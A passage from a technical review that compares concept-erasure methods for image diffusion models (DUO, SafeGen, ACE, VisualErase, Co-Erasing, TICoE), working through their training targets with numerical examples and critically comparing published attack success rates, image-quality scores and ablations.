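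| β | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 89.7 (0.54) | 60.7 (0.32) |
| 500 | 92.6 (0.70) | 75.3 (0.63) |
| 1,000 | 71.6 (0.77) | 61.3 (0.82) |
| 2,000 | 44.2 (0.80) | 18.7 (0.92) |

The nudity results confirm the original claim at the recommended β of 500, but doubling β reduced protection by 21 points. For violence, the stronger edit at β = 250 did worse than β = 500 on both measures.

Shin and colleagues then combined DUO with SLD, which steers sampling away from words for unwanted content. At β = 1,000, this left the nudity defence rate at 71.6%. When they replaced the words with an embedding learned on the DUO model from unsafe images, the rate rose to 99.0%, but similarity fell from 0.74 to 0.63. They conclude that the edited model still contains embeddings tied to the erased content. Some of the gain may come from greater disruption to the images, but the learned embedding also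 produced a harmful image in the original Stable Diffusion, so it does represent the concept.

### How SafeGen replaces nudity with a mosaic

SafeGen trains the denoiser to produce a censored copy of an unsafe image in place of the original. Each of its 100 training triplets contains a pornographic image, a copy in which a separate network has covered the explicit regions with a thick mosaic, and an unrelated everyday photograph of people. Training changes only the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values in the self-attention layers. Li and colleagues chose these layers because self-attention relates every part of an image to every other part, which should help the model locate explicit regions. In their tests, training only these matrices worked better than training all the layers that don't handle text.

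The mosaic loss uses noisy latents of the explicit image and trains the denoiser to remove the noise and the nudity together. Li and colleagues write the noise as simply added to the latent. In terms of the mixing formula used earlier, the target that leads exactly to the mosaic is

ε_target = ε + (α_t/σ_t)(z_nude − z_mosaic)

With the earlier values of α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5, and with z_nude = 1 and z_mosaic = 0.25, the noisy latent is 1.1 and the target is 0.5 + (0.8/0.6) × 0.75 = 1.5. The implied clean latent is then (1.1 − 0.6 × 1.5)/0.8 = 0.25, which equals z_mosaic. The correction added to ε shrinks as α_t falls, so this loss changes the model least near pure noise and more when the image is visible in the latent.

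A retention loss trains the denoiser to predict the true noise on the everyday photographs. It has a weight of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the mosaic loss. Without the retention loss, the edit might damage the model's ability to generate ordinary pictures of people, which share many features with the explicit ones.

### What "text-agnostic" means here

Li and colleagues call SafeGen text-agnostic because it trains only self-attention layers, which take no text, using images alone and the empty prompt. The denoiser runs self-attention and cross-attention for the conditional and unconditional predictions alike, although they associate self-attention with the unconditional prediction and cross-attention with the conditional one. SafeGen works on prompts only because the self-attention layers it trains also run in the conditional prediction.

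Guidance at a scale of 7.5 subtracts 6.5 times the unconditional prediction. If the edit moves only that prediction by 0.1 towards the mosaic, the guided prediction moves 0.65 away from the mosaic. If the edit moves both the conditional and unconditional predictions by 0.1 towards the mosaic, the guided prediction also moves 0.1 towards it. In this simplified case, the change in the conditional prediction must be at least 87% as large as the change in the unconditional one for the edit to help.

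SafeGen never trains on a prompted prediction, so its protection against prompts depends on how well the edit carries over through the shared weights. The results suggest that it does so well. On two sets of SneakyPrompt prompts, SafeGen removed 98.2% and 98.0% of the exposed body parts that a detector found in the original model's images. It removed 92.7% on sexual prompts from I2P. On NSFW-56k, a set of 56,000 captions that another model wrote for pornographic images, it cut the count from 4,533 to 27, a 99.4% reduction. ESD removed between 64% and 85% on the four sets, and the strongest setting of SLD removed between 74% and 83%.

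The comparison with ESD may overstate SafeGen's advantage. Li and colleagues describe ESD as an edit to cross-attention, which matches ESD-x, but Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity. On everyday captions, SafeGen performed slightly worse than the original model, with a CLIP score of 24.33 against 24.56 and an FID of 20.31 against 20.05. These averages are weak evidence of how it affects pictures of people in particular. *ForceForget* (2026) argues that defences in the self-attention layers might degrade harmless images of people and need additional reference photographs. SafeGen does need such photographs for its triplets.

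### How later comparisons rank the two methods

Other groups have measured weaker protection from SafeGen than its developers did. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports that SafeGen's nudity removal rates ranged from 58.6% to 92.3% on its adversarial prompt sets, all below the lowest figure in the original paper. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own defence with 16 earlier ones. The table shows attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in per cent. MMA is a set of optimised adversarial prompts, and visual synonyms are innocent-sounding descriptions that produce images resembling the forbidden content. AdvUnlearn is Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained defence.

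| Defence | I2P | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | Visual synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 | 94 | 98 |
| ESD-u | 39 | 58 | 96 | 80 |
| SafeGen | 16 | 4 | 23 | 24 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
| AEGIS | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

SafeGen does far better than ESD-u, and only AEGIS beats it on MMA. On the other three sets, several defences do better. SafeGen preserves image quality unusually well, with an FID of 67.6 against 68.6 for the unedited model and 77.4 for AdvUnlearn. These values are high because the test used only 1,000 captions. Huang and colleagues wrongly describe SafeGen as acting on cross-attention maps, but they ran the developers' code, so the mistake shouldn't affect their results.

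SafeGen's results still depend on the type of prompt. MMA prompts succeeded about one-eighteenth as often as on the unedited model, but I2P prompts succeeded more than a third as often. One possible reason is that the I2P prompts, written by users of an AI art site, often call for painted or fantastical scenes that may look unlike the images in SafeGen's triplets. Training without text removes the dependence on particular words, but the protection can still depend on which images the developers chose.

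These results don't establish whether DUO or SafeGen is better, because DUO is not among the 16 defences and neither original paper tests the other's method. Huang and colleagues also left out SalUn because its FID exceeded 120. Park and colleagues argue that SafeGen's censored targets could harm image quality and that DUO's pairs are more selective. SafeGen's scores on everyday captions do little to support the concern about quality.

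### Newer generators and similar-looking concepts

Park and colleagues also applied DUO to Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoiser is a transformer rather than the U-Net used in older versions. After the model was trained to forget nudity, its FID was 20.49 at β = 250 and 21.26 at β = 500, slightly better than the original model's 21.83.

*VCE* (2025), short for Visual Contrast Exploitation, erases concepts from LlamaGen, a transformer that generates an image token by token, without denoising. It cut the number of detected nude body parts from 269 to 46. CRE, a competing method, left 47, but 34 of those were exposed female breasts, compared with 5 for VCE. Fine-tuning LlamaGen to answer unsafe prompts with safe images left 187 parts.

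Training on images may also affect unrelated concepts that look very similar to the erased one, as ketchup does to blood. Park and colleagues call this DUO's main limitation. They generated 128 images of each of several such concepts and measured their distance from the original model's images, where 0 means no change. For one red food, the average distance was 0.18 with DUO's settings for black-box attacks and 0.28 with its stronger settings for white-box attacks, compared with 0.58 for ESD and 0.11 for SPM. Including the similar concept in the training pairs might reduce the damage, but they leave this to future work.

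### Attacks that start from an image

SafeGen's four test sets consist entirely of prompts. Even NSFW-56k, which is built from real pornographic images, gives the model only captions of them. DUO is also tested with learned embeddings, but not with image-to-image generation, image-prompt adapters or inverted latents. The comparisons by Shin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues also use prompts to measure defence success.

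SafeGen and DUO should both offer some protection. SafeGen trains the unconditional prediction directly, and sampling from an inverted latent under the empty prompt uses only that prediction. DUO trains on noisy latents of unsafe images, which resemble the starting point of image-to-image generation. But the experiments cover only nudity and violence, and the training images are few and similar to one another. A latent computed from a different kind of picture could still fall outside what either method has learned to change.

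## What changes when the model is also trained under the empty prompt?

The sampler follows only the unconditional prediction when the prompt is empty, but guidance subtracts a multiple of that prediction when there is a prompt. Changing the unconditional prediction can therefore have opposite effects on unprompted and prompted pictures. Moving it away from a concept removes the concept from pictures generated without text but, as with SafeGen, works against erasure in prompted pictures unless the conditional prediction moves too. Moving it towards the concept removes the concept from prompted pictures but may add it to unprompted ones.

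ACE (Anti-Editing Concept Erasure) moves the unconditional prediction towards the concept to stop people from editing existing pictures of it. VisualErase moves both the conditional and unconditional predictions away from the concept so that it can't return when the prompt is empty.

### How ACE uses guidance to block edits

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, start from a failure of ESD. They erased Pikachu from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used the erased model to add sunglasses to a picture of Pikachu. The edit worked, because ESD trains only on the character's name and the editing prompt didn't contain it. (Two other erasure methods from the same year share the acronym: *ACE* (2025), short for Attentional Concept Erasure, and *ACE* (2025), which relies on null-space projection.)

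ACE keeps ESD's loss for the concept's name c and adds a loss for the empty prompt, with this target:

ε_erased(z_t, ∅) ← ε_orig(z_t, ∅) + η [ε_orig(z_t, c) − ε_orig(z_t, ∅)]

This target differs from ESD's only in its plus sign. Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 under the empty prompt and 0.8 for "Pikachu". With η = 3, the value Wang and colleagues use, the target is 0.2 + 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.0. If the prediction for "add sunglasses" stays at 0.3, raising the empty-prompt prediction from 0.2 to 2.0 lowers the guided prediction from 7.5 × 0.3 − 6.5 × 0.2 = 0.95 to 7.5 × 0.3 − 6.5 × 2.0 = −10.75. Pikachu lies in the positive direction, so sampling moves away from it even though the prompt never mentions it. Training may not fully reach the target, so the real change may be smaller.

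Guidance also partly makes up for the weak signal on latents that already show the concept. In the earlier example of a half-denoised Van Gogh, the two original predictions were 0.75 and 0.80. ACE's target is 0.90, only 0.15 above the original unconditional prediction, but guidance turns that difference into a shift of almost −1.

This works only if the conditional prediction does not change. ACE needs the two predictions to move apart, whereas SafeGen needs them to move together. If the prediction for "add sunglasses" also rose by 1.8, the guided prediction would rise by 1.8, towards Pikachu. Wang and colleagues report that the conditional prediction does shift in this way when they train on few examples, and that this weakens the erasure.

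### ACE's safeguard for other concepts

To limit the leakage, ACE adds a retention loss that keeps the model's predictions for related concepts equal to the original model's. When erasing a cartoon character, Wang and colleagues use a language model to help choose 30 others to retain, including Batman and Garfield. The retention loss has a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.19 for the loss on the empty prompt and 0.01 for ESD's loss.

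Related characters have much in common, so a target that points towards Pikachu also points partly towards Mickey Mouse, and guidance steers pictures away from both. To correct this, ACE picks a related character at random at each training step and subtracts a multiple of its direction from the target. The multiple is larger when pictures of the erased character have a high CLIP similarity to the other character's name. If Mickey Mouse's direction is 0.4 and the multiple is 2, the target in the example falls from 2.0 to 1.2.

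The correction is also meant to limit a side effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that pulling the unconditional prediction towards a concept makes the concept more likely to appear in pictures generated without a prompt. ACE's uncorrected target is identical to the guidance formula with a scale of 3, so a model that reached it would treat an empty prompt as the original model treats the word "Pikachu" at that scale. Even the corrected target, 1.2, is further in Pikachu's direction than the original prediction for the name, 0.8.

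A text-free inversion probe would test this weakness directly, but Xiang and colleagues did not include ACE among the twelve methods they tested with TINA+ or in their later comparison with VisualErase. The formula suggests that ACE would do poorly on such a probe.

### How much ACE changes edited pictures

Wang and colleagues measured edits made with two tools. LEDITS++ changes a masked region of a picture and restores the rest, and its prompts here named only the change, such as "sunglasses". MasaCtrl changes a figure's pose, and its prompts included the character's name, as in "Full body shot of Mickey Mouse running". For LEDITS++, they generated 15 pictures of each character with Stable Diffusion 3 and applied 11 edits to each picture. The table gives the CLIP similarity between the edited pictures and the erased character's name (lower is better). RECE is a closed-form method that also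 searches for embeddings that still evoke the concept.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | LEDITS++ | MasaCtrl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.312 |
| ESD | 0.227 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.166 | 0.310 | 0.245 |
| RECE | 0.176 | 0.300 | 0.238 |
| ACE | 0.175 | 0.274 | 0.196 |

The text-keyed methods have almost no effect against LEDITS++ and somewhat more against MasaCtrl, which is consistent with only MasaCtrl's prompts containing the name. ACE does best against both tools. But its similarity under LEDITS++ falls by only 0.034, about a quarter of its drop on ordinary prompts, so many edited pictures probably still resemble the character. LEDITS++ takes much of the result from the source picture, which may leave any erased model little to change. Wang and colleagues don't report how often a judge still recognises the character after an edit, so these results don't give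 an attack success rate.

The ablation links the improvement to training under the empty prompt. With ESD's loss alone, the similarity after LEDITS++ edits was 0.301. Adding the loss on the empty prompt lowered it to 0.285, and adding the retention loss lowered it further to 0.274, as one would expect if leakage had been weakening the effect. The correction for related characters left this figure unchanged but helped the model draw those characters from ordinary prompts. Their similarity to their own names rose from 0.254 to 0.295, close to the unedited model's 0.301.

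To test ACE on nudity, Wang and colleagues transferred its trained weights to Stable Diffusion's inpainting model and edited 200 generated pictures of men and women with 20 prompts, including "naked body" and adversarial text. NudeNet made 30 detections per 100 pictures before editing. After editing, it made 81 with the unprotected model, 40 with ACE and 38 with AdvUnlearn. ACE therefore prevented about four-fifths of the increase, slightly less than AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts.

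ACE's results on ordinary prompts look weaker in an outside test. In the original experiments, NudeNet found 850 exposed body parts in the unedited model's images, 211 in ESD's and 39 in ACE's. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) used 200 other nudity prompts and a different detector. With the benchmark's fixed starting noise, ACE and ESD each produced nudity on 28 of the 200 prompts. With 20 random starting noises per prompt, ACE produced nudity in 491 of 4,000 images and ESD in 510, compared with 3,408 for the unedited model. Among the prompts that had seemed safe with the fixed noise, nudity returned in 4% of ACE's images and 7% of ESD's. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but ACE's fivefold advantage over ESD in the first almost disappears in the second.

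### Building concept-removed counterparts for VisualErase

VisualErase, like DUO and SafeGen, trains on pairs of pictures. One picture shows the concept, and the other is an edited copy with only the concept removed. Xiang and colleagues make the edited copies differently for each kind of concept.

For Van Gogh's style, the whole picture has to change. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes ten realistic versions of each of 100 source pictures through image-to-image generation, which gives 1,000 pairs. ControlNet, an add-on that makes the generator follow an outline or a depth map, preserves the layout.

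The celebrity is Taylor Swift, and there are 50 image pairs. A face detector locates her face, and the same editing tools replace it with an invented woman's face that has the same pose, expression and lighting. The tools generate six candidates per picture. The most natural one is kept, after a check that the detector doesn't list Swift among its top 20 guesses for any of the six.

The nudity set has 109 pairs. NudeNet marks the exposed regions, and an inpainting model adds opaque clothing that suits the scene.

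For faces and nudity, a mask Ω, with values between 0 and 1, blends the edited picture x_edit into the source:

x_ref = Ω ⊙ x_edit + (1 − Ω) ⊙ x_src

Outside the mask the two pictures are identical, pixel for pixel, which DUO's pairs are not.

Xiang and colleagues also tried a commercial GPT-based image service, but its moderation rejected their requests to replace Swift's face. They didn't upload the explicit pictures. So the method currently depends on local generators without such moderation, which could be an obstacle for some developers.

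### The redirection target

Let z_src and z_ref be the latents of the source picture and its counterpart. Training adds noise to the source as usual:

z_t_src = α_t z_src + σ_t ε

VisualErase should turn the noisy source into the counterpart, so Xiang and colleagues set the implied clean latent, (z_t_src − σ_t ε̂)/α_t, equal to z_ref and solve for the noise prediction ε̂:

ε_redir = (z_t_src − α_t z_ref)/σ_t

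For example, let α = 0.8, σ = 0.6, z_src = 1.0, z_ref = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. The noisy latent is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and the target is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.2)/0.6 ≈ 1.57. Solving for the clean latent with this target as the noise gives (1.1 − 0.6 × 1.57)/0.8 ≈ 0.2, which is the counterpart. Using the true noise, 0.5, would give 1.0, which is the source.

Substituting the first formula into the second gives ε_redir = ε + (α_t/σ_t)(z_src − z_ref), which has the same form as SafeGen's mosaic target. Where the two latents agree, the target is the true noise, so the model is trained on ordinary denoising for the background. VisualErase differs from SafeGen in using a natural picture instead of a mosaic as the replacement, and in the prompts under which the model learns it.

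The squared difference between a prediction and ε_redir also equals (α_t/σ_t)² times the squared difference between the implied clean latent and z_ref. The same error in the picture therefore counts almost 10,000 times as much at σ = 0.1, when the image is nearly finished, as at α = 0.1, when it is nearly pure noise. Training gives the most weight to late steps, where the concept is visible. This should help against image-to-image generation from a lightly noised picture. Any protection against inverted latents has to come from the later steps, as with DUO.

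### Why both predictions get the same target

Each training step runs the model twice on the same noisy source latent, once with the source picture's caption c and once with the empty prompt. The loss compares both outputs with the same target:

L_DBR = λ_c ‖ε_erased(z_t_src, c) − ε_redir‖² + λ_u ‖ε_erased(z_t_src, ∅) − ε_redir‖²

DBR stands for dual-branch redirection, and Xiang and colleagues set both weights to 0.5.

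Guidance explains why one term alone could cause trouble. The guidance formula applies to the implied clean latents just as it does to the noise predictions. Take a scale of 7.5 again, and suppose both original predictions lead to the source, 1.0, and training moves a prediction exactly to the counterpart, 0.2, without affecting the other:

| Predictions that training moves | Result with empty prompt | Result with caption |
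|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conditional only | 1.0 | −5.0 |
| Unconditional only | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Moving only the conditional prediction leaves the concept fully available under the empty prompt and overshoots the counterpart when there is a caption. Moving only the unconditional one fixes the empty prompt, but guidance then exaggerates the difference in the wrong direction. When both predictions match the target, their difference is zero, and the result is the counterpart at any guidance scale. (In a real model, shared weights keep the two from moving this independently.)

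### Using the counterparts for retention

VisualErase needs no separate collection of ordinary pictures, because the counterparts double as retention examples. The retention loss adds noise to a counterpart and keeps the erased model's prediction close to that of a frozen copy of the original:

L_retain = ‖ε_erased(z_t_ref, c_r) − ε_orig(z_t_ref, c_r)‖²

c_r is the caption or the empty prompt, chosen at random with equal probability. The total loss is L_DBR plus L_retain. Erasing a style or a celebrity takes 1,000 updates to the attention layers, while erasing nudity takes 5,000 updates to a different set of weights.

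The two losses could conflict near pure noise. With α = 0.1 and the values from the earlier example, the noisy source is about 0.60 and the noisy counterpart about 0.52, a gap that is small compared with the noise. The model can hardly distinguish the two inputs, but one loss trains it to change its prediction and the other trains it to keep it. The conflict is mild because the redirection target at that noise level differs from the true noise by only 0.08. This is another reason to expect most of the erasure to happen in later steps.

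### Recovery rates

Xiang and colleagues tested VisualErase on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with TINA+ and six attacks that use prompts or learned embeddings. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The nudity rates come from the main judge, which relies on a vision-language model.

| | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, TINA+ | 76 | 100 | 42.4 |
| VisualErase, TINA+ | 0 | 6 | 0 |
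| VisualErase, strongest text-based attack | 0 | 8 | 0.1 |

The style result stands out because the eight other methods in the comparison scored between 46% and 74% under the same probe. The nudity result depends more on the judge, since the TINA+ rate is 19.5% when NudeNet is the only judge. For Taylor Swift, three of the text-based attacks produced eight pictures that the face detector accepted. Xiang and colleagues show all eight and argue that none looks like her. The three successes under TINA+ aren't among those eight, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

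The tests are fairly small. The style probe used 50 pictures, and no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 6%. The nudity probe used 118, for which the corresponding limit is about 2.5%. Xiang and colleagues also designed both the probe and the defence. They didn't train on the probe's outputs, but they knew that it runs under the empty prompt, and their loss directly trains the model's prediction under that prompt.

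Although every training counterpart shows natural clothing, the model sometimes replaces nudity with clothing and sometimes with a local blur, like a censor's. One possible reason is the squared loss, because at a noise level where many kinds of clothing would fit, the prediction with the lowest average error is a blend of them.

### Which part of the loss does the work

Xiang and colleagues then removed parts of the loss in the Van Gogh experiment and kept everything else fixed. The unedited model has a TINA+ rate of 76%, an FID of 14.0 and a CLIP score of 26.6.

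| Training loss | TINA+ success (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional only | 66 | 16.0 | 26.8 |
| Unconditional only | 2 | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| Both | 0 | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, with retention | 0 | 14.7 | 26.5 |

Training on concept images with explicit counterparts is not enough by itself. With the conditional loss alone, the probe still recovers the style almost as often as from the unedited model. Training on the same images and target under the empty prompt reduces recovery to 2%. Using both losses gives 0%, but the difference is one picture out of 50, too little to show that the conditional loss adds protection against this probe. The conditional loss probably helps block ordinary and adversarial prompts, but the ablation doesn't report results for those.

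Training under the empty prompt makes the pictures look less like the reference photographs. FID rises to 25.3 with the unconditional loss alone, much more than with the conditional loss. This is expected, because every guided picture depends on the prediction that the unconditional loss changes. Adding the conditional loss lowers FID to 22.0, possibly because the two predictions then move together. Retention lowers FID far more, to 14.7, without letting the style return. The CLIP score barely changes, so the pictures still match their captions even without retention.

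### Where VisualErase remains untested

The measured results cover one generator, one artist, one celebrity and nudity. Xiang and colleagues also erased the tench, a fish, and show pictures in which it doesn't return, but they give no recovery rate because the available classifier labels fishing scenes and other fish as tench.

The VisualErase paper reports no tests with image-prompt adapters, and none of editing or inpainting with the erased model. Editing is the more worrying gap, because VisualErase trains only the source captions and the empty prompt. If someone edits a picture of Taylor Swift with the prompt "add sunglasses", the unconditional prediction should lead away from her. But if the prediction for "add sunglasses" hasn't moved nearly as far, guidance will push the result back towards her, as in the table's third row. The zero rates against adversarial prompts and learned embeddings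 for Van Gogh suggest that the change carries over to other text inputs. But those attacks start from random noise, while an edit starts from a latent that already contains the face. ACE's editing tests would directly measure whether the erasure holds during editing, and TINA+ would directly measure ACE's weakness under the empty prompt.

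## Does it help to show the model reference images while erasing?

DUO, SafeGen and VisualErase use a concept image as the noisy input that the model learns to denoise differently. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Co-Erasing, which uses the image as a second prompt. During training, the model receives the concept's name and a picture of it together, and learns to move away from both. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes TICoE (text-image collaborative erasing), which also combines text with reference images but feeds the images in at a different place.

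Researchers add reference images because a concept's name covers it poorly. Li, Xu and colleagues found that the words "rhodesian" and "birth" could make Stable Diffusion produce nudity. They also took images that had slipped past erasure and used CLIP to measure their similarity to the word "nudity" and to generated nude pictures. The similarity to the pictures was much higher. This comparison is weak evidence, because CLIP tends to rate any two images as more similar than an image and a text.

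### How Co-Erasing adds an image prompt

1. The original model generates concept images from a prompt such as "a photo of church": 200 for nudity or an object, 50 for a style. A classifier discards poor ones.
2. Each training step picks one image at random. CLIP's image encoder and a pretrained part of IP-Adapter convert it into four vectors, each the same length as the 77 vectors of a text prompt.
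3. A refinement step uses the concept's name to filter the image's content.
4. The text and image vectors enter separate cross-attention layers, which share their queries. The denoiser adds the two outputs.
5. ESD's loss updates all the denoiser's weights under this joint condition.
6. After training, the developers remove the image branch, so the finished model has its original architecture.

The training target is ESD's, with an image embedding c_image beside the text embedding c_text:

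ε_erased(z_t, c_text, c_image) ← ε_orig(z_t, ∅) − η [ε_orig(z_t, c_text, c_image) − ε_orig(z_t, ∅)]

In the earlier Van Gogh example, the target was −0.4 at η = 1. If adding a picture raises the original model's prediction for the concept from 0.8 to 1.0, the target becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The picture may therefore help by showing parts of the concept that the name misses, or only by making the push stronger. Li, Xu and colleagues don't compare adding pictures with raising η, which would also strengthen the push without any images.

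### What the refinement step lets through

A generated picture of a church may also contain trees, and erasing everything in the picture would damage those too. The refinement step is an attention operation between the image and the name:

c_image = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The queries Q come from the image, while the keys K and values V are both the text encoder's vectors for the name. Suppose those vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the image vector is (2, 0, 5), whose third position represents trees. The scores are 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 and 0, the weights are 0.76 and 0.24, and the output is (0.76, 0.24, 0), which no longer contains the trees.

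But so is every other visual detail that the text vectors don't contain. As the formula is written, the output is always a weighted average of text vectors, and the image only sets the weights. This seems at odds with the claim that Co-Erasing bypasses the gap between text and images. However, the refined embedding enters the denoiser through the adapter's own keys and values, so it can still have a different effect from an ordinary prompt.

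### Co-Erasing's results

The experiments erased nudity, two artists' styles and five kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used nine earlier methods as baselines. The table gives attack success rates for nudity in per cent, then FID and CLIP score on everyday captions. The unedited model has an FID of 14.8 and a CLIP score of 0.312.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | Learned embeddings | FID | CLIP score |
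|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.4 | 76.1 | 74.6 | 18.2 | 0.302 |
| SalUn | 1.4 | 11.3 | 25.4 | 53.2 | 0.267 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8 | 21.1 | 39.4 | 20.2 | 0.273 |
| Co-Erasing | 0.9 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 0.302 |

SalUn resists adversarial prompts better but severely degrades image quality. Co-Erasing improves greatly on ESD with almost no loss on these two quality measures. Learned embeddings, the only attack here that starts from images, succeeded in 8% to 20% of attempts against Co-Erasing across the eight concepts, compared with 60% to 100% against ESD.

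Li, Xu and colleagues also added the image prompt to MACE, a method for erasing many concepts at once. When MACE erased 100 celebrities, a classifier still recognised them in 4.5% of images, and the image prompt lowered this to 3.1%. Recognition of other celebrities also fell, from 85.1% to 83.9%.

The ablation separates the effect of the image branch from that of the refinement. Each cell gives the percentage of adversarial prompts that succeed, with FID in brackets.

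| Condition during training | Nudity | Van Gogh | Parachute | Church | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 76 (17.3) | 32 (18.7) | 54 (21.4) | 60 (19.4) | 36 (17.4) |
| Text and raw image | 33 (23.0) | 2 (27.2) | 30 (23.6) | 16 (22.4) | 0 (29.5) |
| Refined image | 27 (24.6) | 2 (17.3) | 20 (28.0) | 20 (23.5) | 18 (22.7) |
| Text and refined image | 17 (18.8) | 2 (17.4) | 8 (17.0) | 6 (21.2) | 4 (18.3) |

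Adding raw images makes all five concepts harder to recover but worsens FID for each. Refinement then lowers FID for all five, though only slightly for "church". FID differences of a point or two mean little, because the paper reports two different values for the full method on "tench", 18.3 in the ablation and 16.1 in the main results.

Training on more words can give some of the same benefit as reference images. When ESD trained on ten words for nudity instead of one, the success rate fell from 76% to 30%, with an FID of 17.8. Both figures are better than those for one word plus raw images. The rate was still falling between seven words (38%) and ten (30%), although Li, Xu and colleagues describe the gain from extra words as reaching a plateau. Refined images did better than ten words, with a success rate of 17% and a slightly higher CLIP score.

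Using real photographs as reference images instead of the model's own pictures doubled the success rate of adversarial prompts to 34% and raised FID to 23.9. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that generated images more closely match what the model has learned. However, generated images may omit features the model can still draw. In the failure cases the researchers show, parts of an erased object reappear, and they suggest that the reference images lacked those features.

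### How TICoE combines many prompts with noisy images

TICoE replaces the single name with a blend of descriptions. A language model writes variations, such as "gothic church" and "church tower", and the text encoder turns each into an embedding e_i. At every training step, TICoE draws random weights w_i that are never negative and sum to one, and computes

e_c = Σ w_i e_i

Li, Xiong and colleagues call the set of all such averages a continuous convex concept manifold. If two embeddings were the numbers 1 and 3, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 would give 2.5, and no choice of weights could give 4. They argue that staying between real descriptions keeps the blends meaningful. But apart from a little optional noise, training then doesn't cover embeddings outside this range, and an attacker who optimises an embedding has no reason to stay inside it.

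The reference images are 200 pictures from the original model. TICoE encodes one as a latent and adds noise, as in ordinary training, then makes copies at 75% and 50% of its width and height. For a latent 64 cells wide, the three versions have 64² + 48² + 32² = 7,424 positions. A small transformer relates these positions to one another, and TICoE adds its output for the full-size version, t′, back to the latent:

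z_fused = z + λt′

The fused latent then enters the denoiser, and the loss is ESD's squared error with z_fused as the latent and e_c as the prompt. The defaults are λ = 0.5 and a negative guidance strength of 1. In TICoE, the image is part of the noisy input, whereas Co-Erasing uses it as a prompt. This makes TICoE closer to DUO and SafeGen, though it doesn't use their image-based targets.

TICoE keeps ESD's target, so its training signal also weakens on latents that already show the concept. Li, Xiong and colleagues say that the multiscale representation separates the concept's own features from those that merely accompany it. But no term in the loss enforces this separation, and the loss uses no examples of content to preserve.

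### TICoE's results and its ablation

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5. The baselines were ESD, UCE, SPM, Forget-Me-Not (which suppresses attention to the concept) and Co-Erasing. These are the success rates of adversarial prompts, in per cent:

| Method | Gun | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20 | 71 | 16 | 76 | 64 |
| Co-Erasing | 10 | 56 | 20 | 12 | 18 |
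| TICoE | 2 | 42 | 2 | 5 | 14 |

TICoE's FID (30.9 to 32.8) was about the same as ESD's and lower than Co-Erasing's (34.3 to 36.6). TICoE and Co-Erasing had nearly the same CLIP scores.

Co-Erasing does much worse here than in its own paper, where the rate for nudity was 17%. The new test uses a lower detection threshold and counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity. But ESD's rate on the same test was slightly lower than in the Co-Erasing paper (71% against 76%), so differences in how the two groups trained Co-Erasing may explain part of the gap.

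In the ablation on "gun", removing the blend of prompts raised the success rate from 2% to 38%, while removing the multiscale image representation raised it to 16%, so the blend of prompts seems to matter more. The 14-point effect of the image representation is uncertain, because ordinary changes of settings move the result about as much. Training with 20 prompts gave 12%, training with 40 gave 20%, and using two image scales gave 26%, which is worse than removing the representation altogether. Li, Xiong and colleagues also call the version without the representation "No Multi-Scale", so it may still receive a reference image at one scale. If it does, the paper has no experiment without images.

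### Does image guidance damage things that look similar?

Li, Xiong and colleagues argue that methods such as Co-Erasing pick up shape, pose and setting from their reference images, and so also suppress other objects that share them. To measure this, they introduce Morpho-Contextual Concept Preservation (MCP), a percentage score for how well these related concepts survive. They give no formula, but the score appears to be the share of images in which a classifier still recognises the related object. The first three columns show results after erasing "gun", and the last three show results after erasing "tench".

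| Model | Phone | Camera | Umbrella | Dolphin | Whale | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98 | 93 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| ESD | 80 | 68 | 93 | 95 | 76 | 76 |
| Co-Erasing | 53 | 40 | 56 | 87 | 60 | 48 |
| TICoE | 96 | 92 | 96 | 98 | 95 | 96 |

Co-Erasing's refinement step is meant to prevent this kind of damage, but on these figures it fails. After guns are erased, the model generates fewer than half as many cameras as before, and it scores between 7 and 37 points below ESD, the method Co-Erasing builds on. Co-Erasing's own results don't contradict this. Refinement improves FID on everyday captions, but these rarely involve close relatives of the erased object. Co-Erasing also reports that a classifier recognised 99% of the erased model's images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but an average over classes such as cars, ships and frogs is weak evidence about cameras.

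The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. Neither paper measures damage to neighbouring objects with and without the refinement step, or compares Co-Erasing with an equally strong edit that uses only text. Text-based erasure damages neighbours too, as ESD's camera score shows. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied erasure that redirects one concept's name to another. This method uses no reference images, but it damaged closely related concepts much more than random ones. Redirecting to a distant concept erased more strongly and did the most damage. Some of Co-Erasing's losses could likewise come from the strength of its edit.

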